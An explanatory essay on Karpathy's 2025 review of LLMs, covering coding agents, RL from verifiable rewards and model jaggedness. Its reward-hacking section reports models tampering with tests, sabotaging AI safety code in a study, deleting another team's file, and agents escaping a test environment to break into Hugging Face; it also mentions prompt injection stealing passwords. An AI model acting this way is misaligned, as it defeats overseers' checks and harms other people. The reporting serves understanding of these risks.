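# Andrej Karpathy's "2025 LLM Year in Review"

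## What does Karpathy's review of 2025 say?

Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* is a short essay on what changed that year in large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Karpathy posted it on X on 19 December 2025 and cross-posted it to his blog, with slightly different wording in one passage. It lists six "paradigm changes" that he found notable and mildly surprising. It contains no measurements, and most of the evidence is his own experience with the tools.

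Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, its driving system. Since leaving Tesla in 2022, he has become one of the best-known teachers of AI. He wrote the review while working outside the large AI labs, so his remarks on how they use their computing power are an informed outsider's reading. Five months later, on 19 May 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to work on pretraining (Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Readers may want to know this because the review praises an Anthropic product and criticizes OpenAI, though he wrote it before he took the job.

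### The recipe before 2025

An LLM is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that has learned to predict text. It takes the beginning of a document and returns probabilities for what comes next. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation and adding it to the document.

According to Karpathy, every lab at the start of 2025 built LLMs in roughly the same three stages. The first is pretraining, which he dates to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 around 2020. The network works through a huge collection of documents and adjusts its numbers to predict each next piece of text. The resulting model knows a great deal but only continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Supervised finetuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. The third stage is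 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the LLM is trained towards answers that the second model scores highly. Karpathy dates the last two stages to about 2022 and notes that they take little computation.

The first of his six changes is the addition of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) to this recipe. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths and coding puzzles. He credits it with most of the year's gain in capability. He names OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first RLVR model, and o3, from early 2025, as the one where the difference became obvious.

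The second change is that Karpathy came to picture LLMs as "ghosts" rather than animals, because training shaped them to imitate text, solve puzzles for rewards and win users' votes, whereas evolution shaped us to survive. He calls their abilities jagged because they excel at some hard tasks and fail badly at some easy ones. He also lost trust in benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that labs use to compare models.

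The other four changes concern what people build with the models, and a year is long enough to see where some of that went.

### Cursor and the "LLM app"

Cursor is a code editor in which LLMs write and change code alongside the programmer. It grew very fast in 2025, but Karpathy was more struck that people began to talk about "Cursor for X", where X is some other field. He took this as a sign of a new layer of software between the LLM itself and a particular field.

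An LLM app in this sense does four jobs. The first is "context engineering", which means picking out the right files, notes and instructions and giving them to the model, since its only information about the user's problem is the text it receives. The app also chains many LLM calls together, with one call's output feeding the next, and balances quality against cost (a cheap model can find the file, and an expensive one can plan the change). Third, it provides an interface suited to the work, which for code might show each proposed edit with buttons to accept or reject it. Last, it has an "autonomy slider", a control for how much the model may do before a person checks the work, from finishing a line to reworking a project.

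The open question in 2025 was how much of this app layer, if any, the labs would leave to other companies. Karpathy guessed that they would not take all of it. He suspected that labs would produce models as generally capable as a college graduate, and that app companies would turn teams of these models into working professionals by supplying private data, feedback and ways to act on the world.

In coding, at least, 2026 mostly favored the labs. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July and found that 12% used Cursor at work, down from 18% in January. Over the same period, the share using Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 18% to 39%, and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%. JetBrains sells coding tools, including a rival assistant, so it has a stake in the results, but the gap is large and its own product did not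 rank first.

The owners of Cursor, the most famous independent LLM app, still did well. Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in a deal that took effect on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Verdict (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to compete more directly with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor's experience may not apply to other trades, because coding is the application that labs care about most and their own staff use it heavily. Nobody has shown that accounting or radiology will go the same way. Independence from any one lab also has a practical benefit. In *Cursor vs Claude Code vs Codex*, the app developer van der Lee (2026) says that one reason for choosing Cursor is that it offers models from several companies, so users can try a new one the day it comes out.

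### Claude Code and the user's own computer

Karpathy calls Claude Code the first convincing demonstration of what an LLM agent looks like. An agent is an LLM that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. Claude Code reads files, edits them, runs the tests, looks at the errors and tries again. Anthropic released it quietly in February 2025. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recalls in *2025* that it was the second item in an announcement about something else.

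Karpathy considers it just as important that Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. He thinks OpenAI was wrong to aim its early Codex agents at containers, which are sealed-off temporary computers in a data centre, with ChatGPT as the control panel. He argues that while AI abilities are still so uneven, it makes more sense for the agent to run on the developer's own computer, even if swarms of agents in the cloud may feel like the end goal.

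The two versions of the review differ here. On X, Karpathy described running agents on the computer, "hand in hand with developers and their specific setup". The blog version is more exact. It says the important thing is the computer that is already switched on, with its installed programs, data, passwords and settings, and the quick back-and-forth it allows, rather than where the model itself runs. The blog version also limits the criticism to OpenAI's *early* efforts, which is fairer because by the end of 2025 OpenAI had a command-line Codex too, and Anthropic had put a version of Claude Code on the web in October, five months after OpenAI's cloud product.

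A good objection is that an agent with access to your files and passwords can also wipe the files, or give the passwords to an attacker who has hidden instructions in a web page. Willison therefore likes that cloud agents don't run on the user's own computer, which Karpathy counts against them. With no personal computer to damage, the agent can run without asking permission at every step.

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic offer agents that run on the user's computer and agents that run in the cloud. Several Codex agents can now work on a Mac at once without interfering with its owner's other apps, according to TechRadar's *Codex can now operate your computer alongside you*. In June OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, whose technology gives agents lasting cloud workspaces, so that long jobs don't have to stay on the machine where they began. On 30 September VeitB (2026) announced reusable cloud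 environments with the user's code, scripts and settings already in place, in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Anthropic runs the web version of Claude Code in the cloud, where tasks continue after the user disconnects, and lets people combine cloud and local sessions on one project.

The reusable environments look like a concession to Karpathy's argument that the agent needs the developer's set-up, because they copy that set-up. Sometimes copying it is impossible. Van der Lee builds mobile apps, which require Apple's Xcode. Xcode runs only on a Mac, while many cloud agents run on Linux, and an agent that cannot build and test an app is not much use for writing it. Van der Lee has no trouble using cloud agents for websites, and connects to a Mac mini at home when away from the desk.

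It is hard to tell how much work people give to each kind of agent. JetBrains reports that 90% of professional developers use coding agents at least weekly, but that figure combines local and cloud agents. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) relies on the marks that agents leave on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Claude Code's mark was on 16.9% of 1,990 recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Codex leaves a countable mark only when it works in the cloud, so the comparison omits its local work.

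### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in an offhand post earlier in 2025. It means making software by describing in English what you want and forgetting that the code exists. In the review, he says that AI became good enough for this in 2025, and that code is now "free, ephemeral, malleable, discardable after single use". He vibe coded a fast tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for an LLM) in Rust, a programming language he hadn't learned well enough to write it himself. He also vibe coded whole apps just to find a single bug.

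Karpathy sees vibe coding as another example of ordinary people gaining far more from LLMs than professionals, companies or governments do. He contrasts this with most technologies, which he says reach governments and corporations first.

This is one of the weaker claims in the review. The examples are all the work of an expert programmer. Usage figures from OpenAI and three universities, reported in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), also suggest the opposite for agents. Of the text people generated with Codex and ordinary ChatGPT, Codex accounted for 63% at outside organisations and 16.5% among individual users. Volume of text is a poor measure of benefit, since agents produce far more of it than chats do, and someone who makes one small app for a family business may gain a lot from very little text. But if ordinary people benefited most from coding agents, the gap would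 probably be narrower.

At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* in April 2026, Karpathy distinguished vibe coding from what he now called "agentic engineering". He said vibe coding raises the floor by letting anyone make something, while agentic engineering is the professional discipline of going faster with agents while keeping software as sound and secure as before. The edited transcript in Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, includes an example of why that discipline is needed. His app MenuGen let people sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. His agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, but many people use different addresses for the two and might never have received the credits they paid for. An engineer would readily see that the app should give each user a permanent ID and tie everything to it, but someone who has forgotten that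 the code exists would miss this.

Karpathy compared agents to interns who remember every detail of a programming library but need a person to own the specification and judge the result. He also thought that people who are very good at this would gain much more than the tenfold advantage that programmers used to attribute to their best colleagues. That is in tension with the review, which presents ordinary people as the main winners. Both could be true if newcomers' gains are measured from zero, but his emphasis has clearly moved from ordinary people to experts.

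Working programmers may not supervise agents this closely. Amplifying looked at 268 agent-written changes accepted by established public projects in or just before August 2026, and found that someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The author may have read the rest carefully.

### Nano Banana and the app that became unnecessary

The last item on the list is Nano Banana, an image model Google released in August 2025. A stronger Pro version followed in November, which Willison found good enough for detailed infographics. Karpathy sees Nano Banana as a first hint of a graphical interface for LLMs. He compares chatting with a model to typing commands into a computer console in the 1980s. Text suits the machine, but people find reading slow and prefer visual information, which is why computers acquired windows and icons. He thinks LLMs should likewise answer in pictures, slides,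 animations and small web apps, and he considers emoji and bulleted lists a crude start. Nano Banana impressed him because it combines writing, drawing and knowledge of the world in a single model.

The best illustration is MenuGen, an app that took a photo of a restaurant menu, read the names of the dishes, had an image generator draw each one and laid out the results on a page. Karpathy told the Sequoia audience that the app "shouldn't exist", because he had since seen someone do the same job with a single request. They gave the photo to Gemini, Google's LLM, and asked it to use Nano Banana to put pictures of the dishes onto the menu. Gemini returned the same menu with the food drawn in.

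This is also relevant to how thick the app layer will be, because a model that turns a photo directly into a finished picture leaves nothing for an app to organise. But this is one rather convenient case, since few programs only turn one image into another. A picture of a menu is also still some way from an interface, because nothing in it responds to a click. Such interfaces may not come from image models at all. By November 2026, Willison was arguing in the title of a post that illustrations an AI draws by writing code are more useful. Karpathy's list also included web apps, so that would count against Nano Banana more than against the general idea.

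Karpathy ends the review by calling LLMs a new kind of intelligence, "simultaneously a lot smarter than I expected and a ...". He still considers them extremely useful, and doubts that the industry has realised even a tenth of the potential that models already had in December 2025.

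## How does training on verifiable rewards work, and did it drive the progress of 2025?

Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model try a task and then strengthens whatever earned a reward. In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks each attempt. For a maths problem the verifier may compare the final answer with the correct one, and for a coding task it can run software tests. Nobody has to write out a good solution for the model to copy. Karpathy thinks this is why RLVR could do what the older training stages couldn't, since people don't know which intermediate steps would suit an LLM best and training has to find them by trial and error.

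### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the model writes eight attempts at a maths problem. They differ because an LLM picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Each attempt contains working and then a final answer, marked so the verifier can find it. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard method before proposing an improvement, and uses the simplest reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't.

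A widely used way to turn these rewards into a lesson is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the others in its group and gives it an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training then adjusts the network to make every token in the two correct attempts a little more likely in its context, and every token in the six wrong ones a little less likely.

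| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Some later versions of GRPO discard such groups. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

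GRPO also limits how far one update can go, which stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once. It divides each token's new probability by its old one and gives no credit for moving that ratio beyond a set range. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization* uses limits of 0.8 and 1.28. If a token in a correct attempt started with a probability of 10%, raising it above 12.8% earns no further credit.

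In October 2025, two months before the review, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning is "terrible" because it treats every token in an attempt alike. When an attempt succeeds, training rewards any wrong turns, and any errors that happened to cancel out, as much as the steps that helped. A person who had solved the problem would go back over the work to see which steps had helped. Karpathy called the method "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt yields only one score, at the end.

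Training on verifiable rewards gets very little information from each attempt. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and about 0.81 bits when the model succeeds a quarter of the time, yet a single attempt can run to 20,480 tokens in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization*. In pretraining, by contrast, every token is a prediction that training can correct. Karpathy also told Patel that everything people had before was much worse, so his complaint about the method is compatible with the review's enthusiasm for it.

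In January 2025, DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration that the method works anyway. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its pretrained V3 model using GRPO, skipping supervised finetuning and rewarding the model for correct answers and for putting its working in the right place. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school maths contest, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over the training run. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back and recheck its earlier steps, though no one had written examples of this for it. The responses were hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added some supervised training to make the more usable R1.

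### Where the computing power went

According to Karpathy's review, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) took up compute that labs had originally intended for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size while RL runs grew much longer, and Karpathy attributes most of the year's progress to these longer runs.

OpenAI fits the description best. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to more RL and other training after pretraining.

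Figures since published by Anthropic's chief science officer support the same conclusion. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, looks at pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, from 0.902 to 0.904. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

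GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI used far more computation to pretrain it. Its loss is lower, at about 0.876, but it scores only 137. The larger pretraining run came with a gain of 10 points over GPT-4o, while the training that produced o3 came with a gain of 22. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the test set-ups differed. GPT-4.5 also did not go through the same reasoning training, so we can't tell from its score what a bigger pretrained model and a long RL run would have achieved together.

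The amount of computation used for RL grew a lot during the year. By DeepSeek's figures, training R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), around 5% of what V3 had needed. By July, Elon Musk's xAI was describing the RL for its Grok 4 model as "at pretraining scale". According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor later did 20 times as much RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 as for the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model, and post-training used more computation than pretraining had.

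It is less clear that labs moved their computing power to RL because it was the better use of it. SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI has now fixed its "pretraining problems", which suggests that pretraining there had partly stalled. OpenAI's data is consistent with either explanation. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that its loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterward, roughly seven times faster. Pretraining had slowed but had not reached its limit. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says it had merely become boring, while RLVR got the attention.

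Other labs may not have sped up when OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each lab's best scores separately and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same RL speed-up arriving later. But Anthropic was already getting some benefit from RL before then. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

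Across the industry, the timing supports Karpathy's claim only loosely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup in its index to April 2024, some months before o1 came out, and says only that this "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and more RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is firmer. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and identified reasoning models as the cause. Karpathy's claim looks right for OpenAI and plausible for the other labs, as long as "RLVR" includes everything labs improved after pretraining.

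According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, much less than outsiders had estimated. That total includes RL, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms that get more ability from the same computation. The largest models may have used more operations, and none of this is about 2025. Still, if labs were learning to use each operation better, how they divided their computing power between pretraining and RL explains only part of the gain.

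### Buying ability with longer reasoning

Karpathy also writes that RLVR gave developers a new "knob". They could improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which used more computation per question.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for download in August 2025. Users can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and OpenAI reported that it scored 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% at those settings on the AIME 2025 contest without tools. All three settings use the same network, so the higher scores required no further training.

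Length alone isn't worth much, however, and some of it may be a side effect of the training formula. The original GRPO divides an attempt's effect on training by the number of tokens in it, so a long wrong attempt gets a weaker correction on each token than a short wrong one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and found that removing it curbed the growth in length of wrong answers without hurting accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's longer responses probably contained both useful checking and padding.

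### New strategies, or old ones made reliable

Karpathy says that LLMs trained with RLVR "spontaneously develop strategies" such as breaking a problem into parts and backtracking. Researchers have argued since early 2025 over whether these strategies are new. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes rechecked its own work before any RL, so at least some of the strategies were not new.

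The best-known challenge is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared base models with the same models after RLVR, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct. The RLVR-trained models did clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. Given enough attempts, each base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. On this evidence, RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and may even reduce the range of problems it can solve.

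The arithmetic of GRPO makes this plausible. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. But a training group of eight attempts will contain no success about 97% of the time, which leaves nothing to learn from. RLVR is therefore good at strengthening what a model already does occasionally, but poor at finding what the model almost never does. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

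One reply is that counting any correct answer overstates the base model's reasoning ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right one through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead even with many attempts. They used another LLM to judge the reasoning, which introduces its own errors.

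In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of much longer training by training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were smallest where the base model was already strong, as it often was in maths. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore partly reflect short training on familiar kinds of problem.

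The 2026 paper on experience-augmented training offers some indirect evidence. The researchers first trained a copy of a base model with ordinary RLVR. They then trained a new model from the same base, using the first copy in one of every 16 attempts for the first 60 training steps. In those attempts, when the new model chose a token with high confidence but the first copy gave it a low probability, a token from the first copy replaced it. The resulting models beat those from existing RLVR methods on five benchmarks. Since both copies started from the same base model, ordinary RLVR had evidently left some of the base model's ability unused. It is still unclear whether a base model could have reached the same solutions with enough luck.

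The distinction matters less to users than it sounds, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can tell which attempt was right. Contest problems are also a narrow set of tasks in which to look for new strategies.

### Can a model game the rewards?

Karpathy's review calls RLVR's reward functions "objective (non-gameable)" and says this allows such long training. The best defence of that wording is a comparison with RLHF, in which an LLM trained for long enough against a model of people's preferences will produce text that scores highly but that no person would want. In the October interview, Karpathy described an LLM judge that gave perfect marks to answers ending in gibberish like "dhdhdhdh". A program that compares two numbers doesn't have this weakness, so he is more or less right about contest maths, although flawed working that reaches the correct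 answer still earns the full reward.

Karpathy's argument is weaker for software. Tests check only some of what a program should do, so code can pass them without doing the job. An agent with access to the files may also be able to interfere with the tests. Earning the reward in these ways is called reward hacking, and longer training gives a model more chances to discover how to do it.

In November 2025, a month before the review, Anthropic published evidence that a model that learns to cheat in training can start to misbehave in other ways. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) chose coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could cheat on. They gave a model documents that described such cheating, then trained it on the tasks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly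 in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the hints, the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

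A year later, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares many commercial models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, achieves a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

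These tests measure how finished models behave, so they can't show how often a verifier rewarded cheating during training. Automated checks can also miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an LLM to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

A low average also doesn't rule out a serious incident. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Yet the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use RL heavily, so it is hard to blame RL alone. The design of the tasks and the checks around them probably matter a great deal,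 and labs can't assume that a verifier is "non-gameable", even though they should want it to be.

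## Why are the models brilliant at some tasks and poor at others?

People called AI "jagged" before labs were using RLVR. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. It improved their work on most tasks, but on one task, chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The consultants had little warning, because the model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. Karpathy began using the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 and worked out an explanation in three essays in the autumn of 2025, shortly before the review.

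### Ghosts and animals

The first essay is a reply to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI should learn from its own experience, as animals do, and that starting from human text is a mistake. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) answered that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution put most of that skill into its DNA. An LLM needs a starting point too, and nobody is going to rerun evolution, so it gets one from pretraining on internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

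This process produces a "ghost", an imperfect copy of what people have written, modified by some further training. Karpathy thinks more training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy explains why LLMs are uneven by comparing the pressures that shaped them with those that shaped animals. According to the review, LLMs are pushed to imitate text, collect rewards and please users. An animal has to eat, escape, find its way and deal with rivals, in a world where "failing at any task means death". An LLM faces no such penalty for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and nothing in its training forces its worst abilities up towards its best.

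This overstates the biology. Animals survive many failures, and evolution leaves odd gaps in their abilities. Moths circle lamps, and small birds keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has outgrown them. LLMs also face some selection against embarrassing mistakes, since labs have now mostly fixed their failure to count the r's in "strawberry". But a weaker claim is plausible: an animal has to manage a whole set of tasks at once, while companies choose an LLM's training tasks one at a time.

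### What a model can practise

In his essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that we should expect models to be strong at tasks they can practise. The training environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each attempt.

Fixing a bug in a program that has good tests meets all three conditions. A lab can restore the original files after each attempt, run thousands of attempts in parallel and use the tests to score them. Choosing which of two products a small company should launch meets none. The company can't reset the market and launch the other product, each attempt takes years, and if the product sells well, nobody can tell how much of that was due to the choice. For tasks like this, Karpathy says, ability has to come from imitation or, if it carries over, from training on other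 tasks. He expects models to lag at creative and strategic work, and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

But models also fail at tasks that are very easy to check, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", which a program can do instantly. By April 2026 Karpathy had added a second condition. In *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), a transcript of his conversation at Sequoia's AI Ascent, he attributes jaggedness to "some kind of combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". Labs build training environments for work that is worth money, such as coding, but skip many others that would be just as easy to build.

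Karpathy's example is chess. Models improved a lot at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many people took this for general progress, but he says OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to pretraining. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) confirms at least that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, and only those of players rated 1800 or higher. The model learned from those games by imitating text, so the example supports the "labs care" explanation but has little to do with verifiable rewards.

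The second condition makes the theory more accurate but much harder to test, because any success or failure can be explained by whether the lab cared about the task. Labs rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check. Karpathy also seems to consider the theory unfinished. Ten days after the talk, he wrote on X, "Still not 100% satisfied with this" (Karpathy, 2026).

### A puzzle with known training data

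One way round the secrecy is to train a small model yourself. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, did this with the 15 puzzle, in which you slide numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He used a conventional algorithm to solve a million random boards, then wrote each board and its solution as a sequence of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the board was solved. He trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, solely to predict the next symbol in these sequences.

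Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 random boards it had not seen in training. It solved 2,998 of them, nearly always with exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet when he gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

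This happens because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards would probably include none. The training data included the last move of a solution a million times, but always at the end of a long series of moves. No example began with a nearly finished board written out.

This supports Karpathy's general idea that ability follows the training data and can stop abruptly where the data stops. It isn't evidence for the part about rewards, because the model was trained without them and imitation alone was enough to make it jagged. Commercial LLMs train on far more varied material, so their gaps are unlikely to be as clean as this one and may be harder to find.

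### Do models still fail the car-wash question?

Karpathy's favourite recent example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. He told the Sequoia audience it was "insane" that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program and still tell him to walk.

The question comes from a Mastodon post by Kévin, who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). In February 2026 the AI company Opper asked 53 models the same question, ten times each. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that only five were right every time and 33 were never right. One of the five was Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model Karpathy was complaining about, so his example may depend on the settings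 or on luck.

The blogger chorrocks reports in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that in March, models also got a similar question wrong more than half the time. None of these tests covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. These models may well pass, but the question is now so famous that we would learn little from a pass.

Small changes in presentation strongly affect the models' answers. When Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away* offered "take my car" as the alternative to walking, all six models chose it. When the original question appeared inside an unfinished computer program, 15 of the 26 models that Opper tested wrongly chose walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given only a short set of instructions on how to reason. When the same instructions were placed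 inside two longer prompts, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

So the models often have the relevant knowledge and don't use it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how this happens in seven models with downloadable weights. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "walk" as the distance to the car wash varied from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. Distance shouldn't affect the answer for the car wash. But in every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need to bring the car only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In six of the models, that shift was too small at short distances, and they switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3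 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly mainly because it didn't lean much towards walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A right answer can therefore be as misleading as a wrong one. Li and colleagues also wrote 100 everyday choices in two versions, with a small edit that reversed the sensible answer. For example, you need a vehicle to move a couch but can carry a lamp. Their measure is:

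selectivity = (how often the model takes the cautious option when it is needed) − (how often it does so when it isn't)

On this test, the best models are about as sensible as people. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 took the cautious option every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of about 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88. The human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their answers also helped select the questions.

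Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, report much worse results. They wrote 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the impossibility with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected the premise 54.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 14.4% of the time, even though it had topped Li and colleagues' test, which also involved hidden conditions. The researchers kept requests that had already fooled a strong model, so these rates don't measure how often models make this mistake in normal use.

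Some of this probably comes from the pressure for users' approval that Karpathy describes. Wu and colleagues found that when GLM-5.1 noticed the trap, it still carried out the request 86.2% of the time, which looks more like an effect of that pressure than a missing skill. Practice on maths problems might also play a part, since nearly every number in such a problem is meant to be used, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

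### Are people any less jagged?

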